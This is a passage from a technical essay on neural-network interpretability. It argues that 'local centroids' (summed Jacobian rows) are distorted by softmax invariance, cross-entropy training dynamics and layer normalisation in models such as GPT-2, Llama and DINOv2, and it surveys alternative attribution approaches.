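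The example is an instance of a general fact about softmax. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but can alter the logits' gradients arbitrarily. With $K$ classes, the centroid changes by $K\,\nabla g(x)$. The sum of the logits is $K$ times their mean, which is exactly the part that softmax discards. Subtracting the mean from every logit therefore makes the centroid zero for every input without changing the probabilities.

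Computing centroids from the probabilities instead doesn't help. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero everywhere.

Two classifiers can compute the same probabilities and have completely different logit centroids. By the standard of Yao and colleagues, a claim about these centroids is therefore not a claim about the function from inputs to probabilities. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same weakness in a related method, using an image classifier whose heatmaps change radically after a modification that leaves its outputs the same.

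One might hope that ordinary training gives the sum of the logits a useful meaning, but the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, provides no reason for this. Let the logits be $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the last hidden activation, let $p$ be the vector of probabilities, and let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = (p - e_y)\,h^\top.$$

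The entries of $p$ add up to 1, and so do those of $e_y$, so the rows of this gradient add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the rows of $W$. The centroid weights the hidden units by that sum, which stays at its random starting value or, under weight decay, shrinks towards zero. Other training methods, such as Adam, can change the sum, but the change itself doesn't improve the predictions. Training does shape how the hidden units respond to the input, and the centroid reflects those responses, but it doesn't weight the units by their importance to the classification.

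An older result of Walker and colleagues shows how far the cancellation can go. In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues derived the Jacobian that minimises cross-entropy when its size is limited and the offsets are zero. For an input $x$ with $C$ possible classes, the row for the correct class is $a\,x^\top$ and every other row is $b\,x^\top$, with

$$a = \frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(C-1)}{C}}, \qquad b = -\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{C(C-1)}},$$

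where $\alpha$ is the limit on the sum of the Jacobian's squared entries. With ten classes and $\alpha = \lVert x \rVert = 1$, $a$ is 0.949 and $b$ is −0.105. Since $a + (C-1)b = 0$, the rows cancel and the centroid is zero. The paper proposes measuring how closely centroids align with inputs to follow a network's progress, but at this optimum there is nothing left to align. With squared error, $b$ is zero and the centroid is $a\,x$, so the method works as intended.

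### What the saliency maps may show

The problem with softmax matters most for the saliency maps, because those for the full classifier use its final scores. Each of those maps is the gradient of the sum of all the class scores, so it doesn't show why the network chose one class over another, and its most recognisable contents may have little to do with the choice.

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reconstructs images from the logits of a ResNet-152, a large image classifier, and finds that offsets shared by all the logits reflect the image's contrast and sharpness. This gives a clue about what the sum contains in a trained network. A gradient of the shared offset would plausibly highlight edges, which would look like an outline of the object.

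Srinivas and Fleuret suggest another reason why gradients can look meaningful. If each logit is interpreted as an estimate of how probable the picture is given the class, the gradient points towards pictures that are more probable under that estimate. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with an added objective that improved these estimates. The gradients became more structured and performed better as explanations, while accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. The clarity of a saliency map is therefore a poor measure of how well it explains a classification. Srinivas and Fleuret also conjecture that adversarial training has a similar effect, which could explain why Walker and colleagues got clearer pictures from the adversarially trained network.

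None of this shows that the local centroids are wrong for any particular image. A better test would be to change the highlighted pixels and measure the effect on the probabilities.

### Centroids inside a transformer

Most of the other experiments used MLP blocks in the middle or near the end of a transformer, where softmax over classes plays no direct role. Suppose neuron $j$ of such a block has input weights $w_j$, offset $b_j$, output weights $o_j$ and activation function $\varphi$. The block's centroid is

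$$\mu_x = \sum_j (\mathbf 1^\top o_j)\; \varphi'(w_j^\top x + b_j)\; w_j.$$

With ReLU units, $\varphi'$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one, so the centroid is a fixed linear function of the pattern of active and inactive neurons. Looking for directions among centroids of a single block therefore means looking for linear structure in that pattern, which is a coarse record of the hidden activations. The pattern ignores how strongly each neuron fires, which may explain some of the better results. But the LCH is then closer to the LRH than it appears, because it applies the same idea to different numbers inside the network.

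The factor $\mathbf 1^\top o_j$, the sum of a neuron's output weights, is a problem in GPT-2. An MLP block adds its output to the residual stream, and every later layer starts with layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the stream's units. Adding the same number to every unit therefore has no effect on later computation. The centroid of a GPT-2 MLP block is the gradient of the sum of the block's outputs, and no later layer uses that sum because it is proportional to their mean.

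This affects the search for neuron 892. If one removes neuron $j$ and ignores the normalisation before the block, the centroid changes by a vector of length

$$|\mathbf 1^\top o_j| \cdot |\varphi'(w_j^\top x + b_j)| \cdot \lVert w_j \rVert.$$

In a stream with only two units, two otherwise identical neurons could have output weights of (3, −3) and (0.1, 0.1). The first scores zero even though it can change later layers considerably. The second has a positive score, but subtracting the mean removes everything it writes. Neuron 892 did score highly, perhaps because of its input weights or its slope, but the score doesn't measure the effect that makes the neuron important.

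The extent of the problem depends on the architecture. Llama's normalisation doesn't subtract the mean, so the equally weighted sum of the outputs is an arbitrary combination that can affect later layers. DINOv2 does subtract the mean, but it first multiplies each of the block's outputs by a separate learned factor, so the combination that has no effect on later layers may not be the equally weighted sum.

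A centroid also reflects only the part of the network it is computed from. The Llama probes used a block in layer 12 of 32, and the centroids would be the same if the 20 later layers were replaced with random ones. A property could therefore determine which neurons in the block are active and still have no effect on the answer. Showing that the whole network uses a property, and not just the block, requires either computing centroids for a part that extends to the output or intervening on the network.

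### Keeping more of the Jacobian

Many of these problems come from compressing the Jacobian into one vector, not from studying local maps. To study a particular decision, researchers can replace the vector of ones with weights that represent it. For the two-score classifier, the weights (1, −1) give (2, 0), the gradient of $z_1 - z_2 = 2s$. This correctly shows what the classifier uses, and adding $g(x)$ to both scores doesn't change it. But it is an ordinary gradient, it requires choosing the decision in advance, and it is still the same for squares and circles.

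*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* keeps the full matrix instead. It represents a language model's computation on a given input as a linear map and decodes the map's singular vectors, the directions along which it acts most strongly, into recognisable concepts. Keeping the matrix avoids cancellation between outputs, but a map between two 1,280-dimensional spaces has about 1.6 million entries and changes with every input. Centroids are attractive largely because they reduce each map to a vector that existing tools can handle.

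According to Ziyin et al., in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, activations, weights and gradients tend to align during training. This may explain why centroids and activations often give related results. Where that happens, directions found among centroids may resemble those found among activations, so success with one would not show that the other is the wrong object to study.

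Centroids also seem better suited to some computations than to others. In *GrokAlign*, Walker and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition by discovering an algorithm. The alignment between centroids and inputs followed test accuracy less clearly than in their image classifiers, and a penalty on the size of the Jacobian did not speed up learning, although it had elsewhere. They suggest that an algorithmic solution doesn't entirely fit the centroid perspective. When they froze the matrices that the algorithm depends on, the network learned a solution more like classification, and the penalty helped again.
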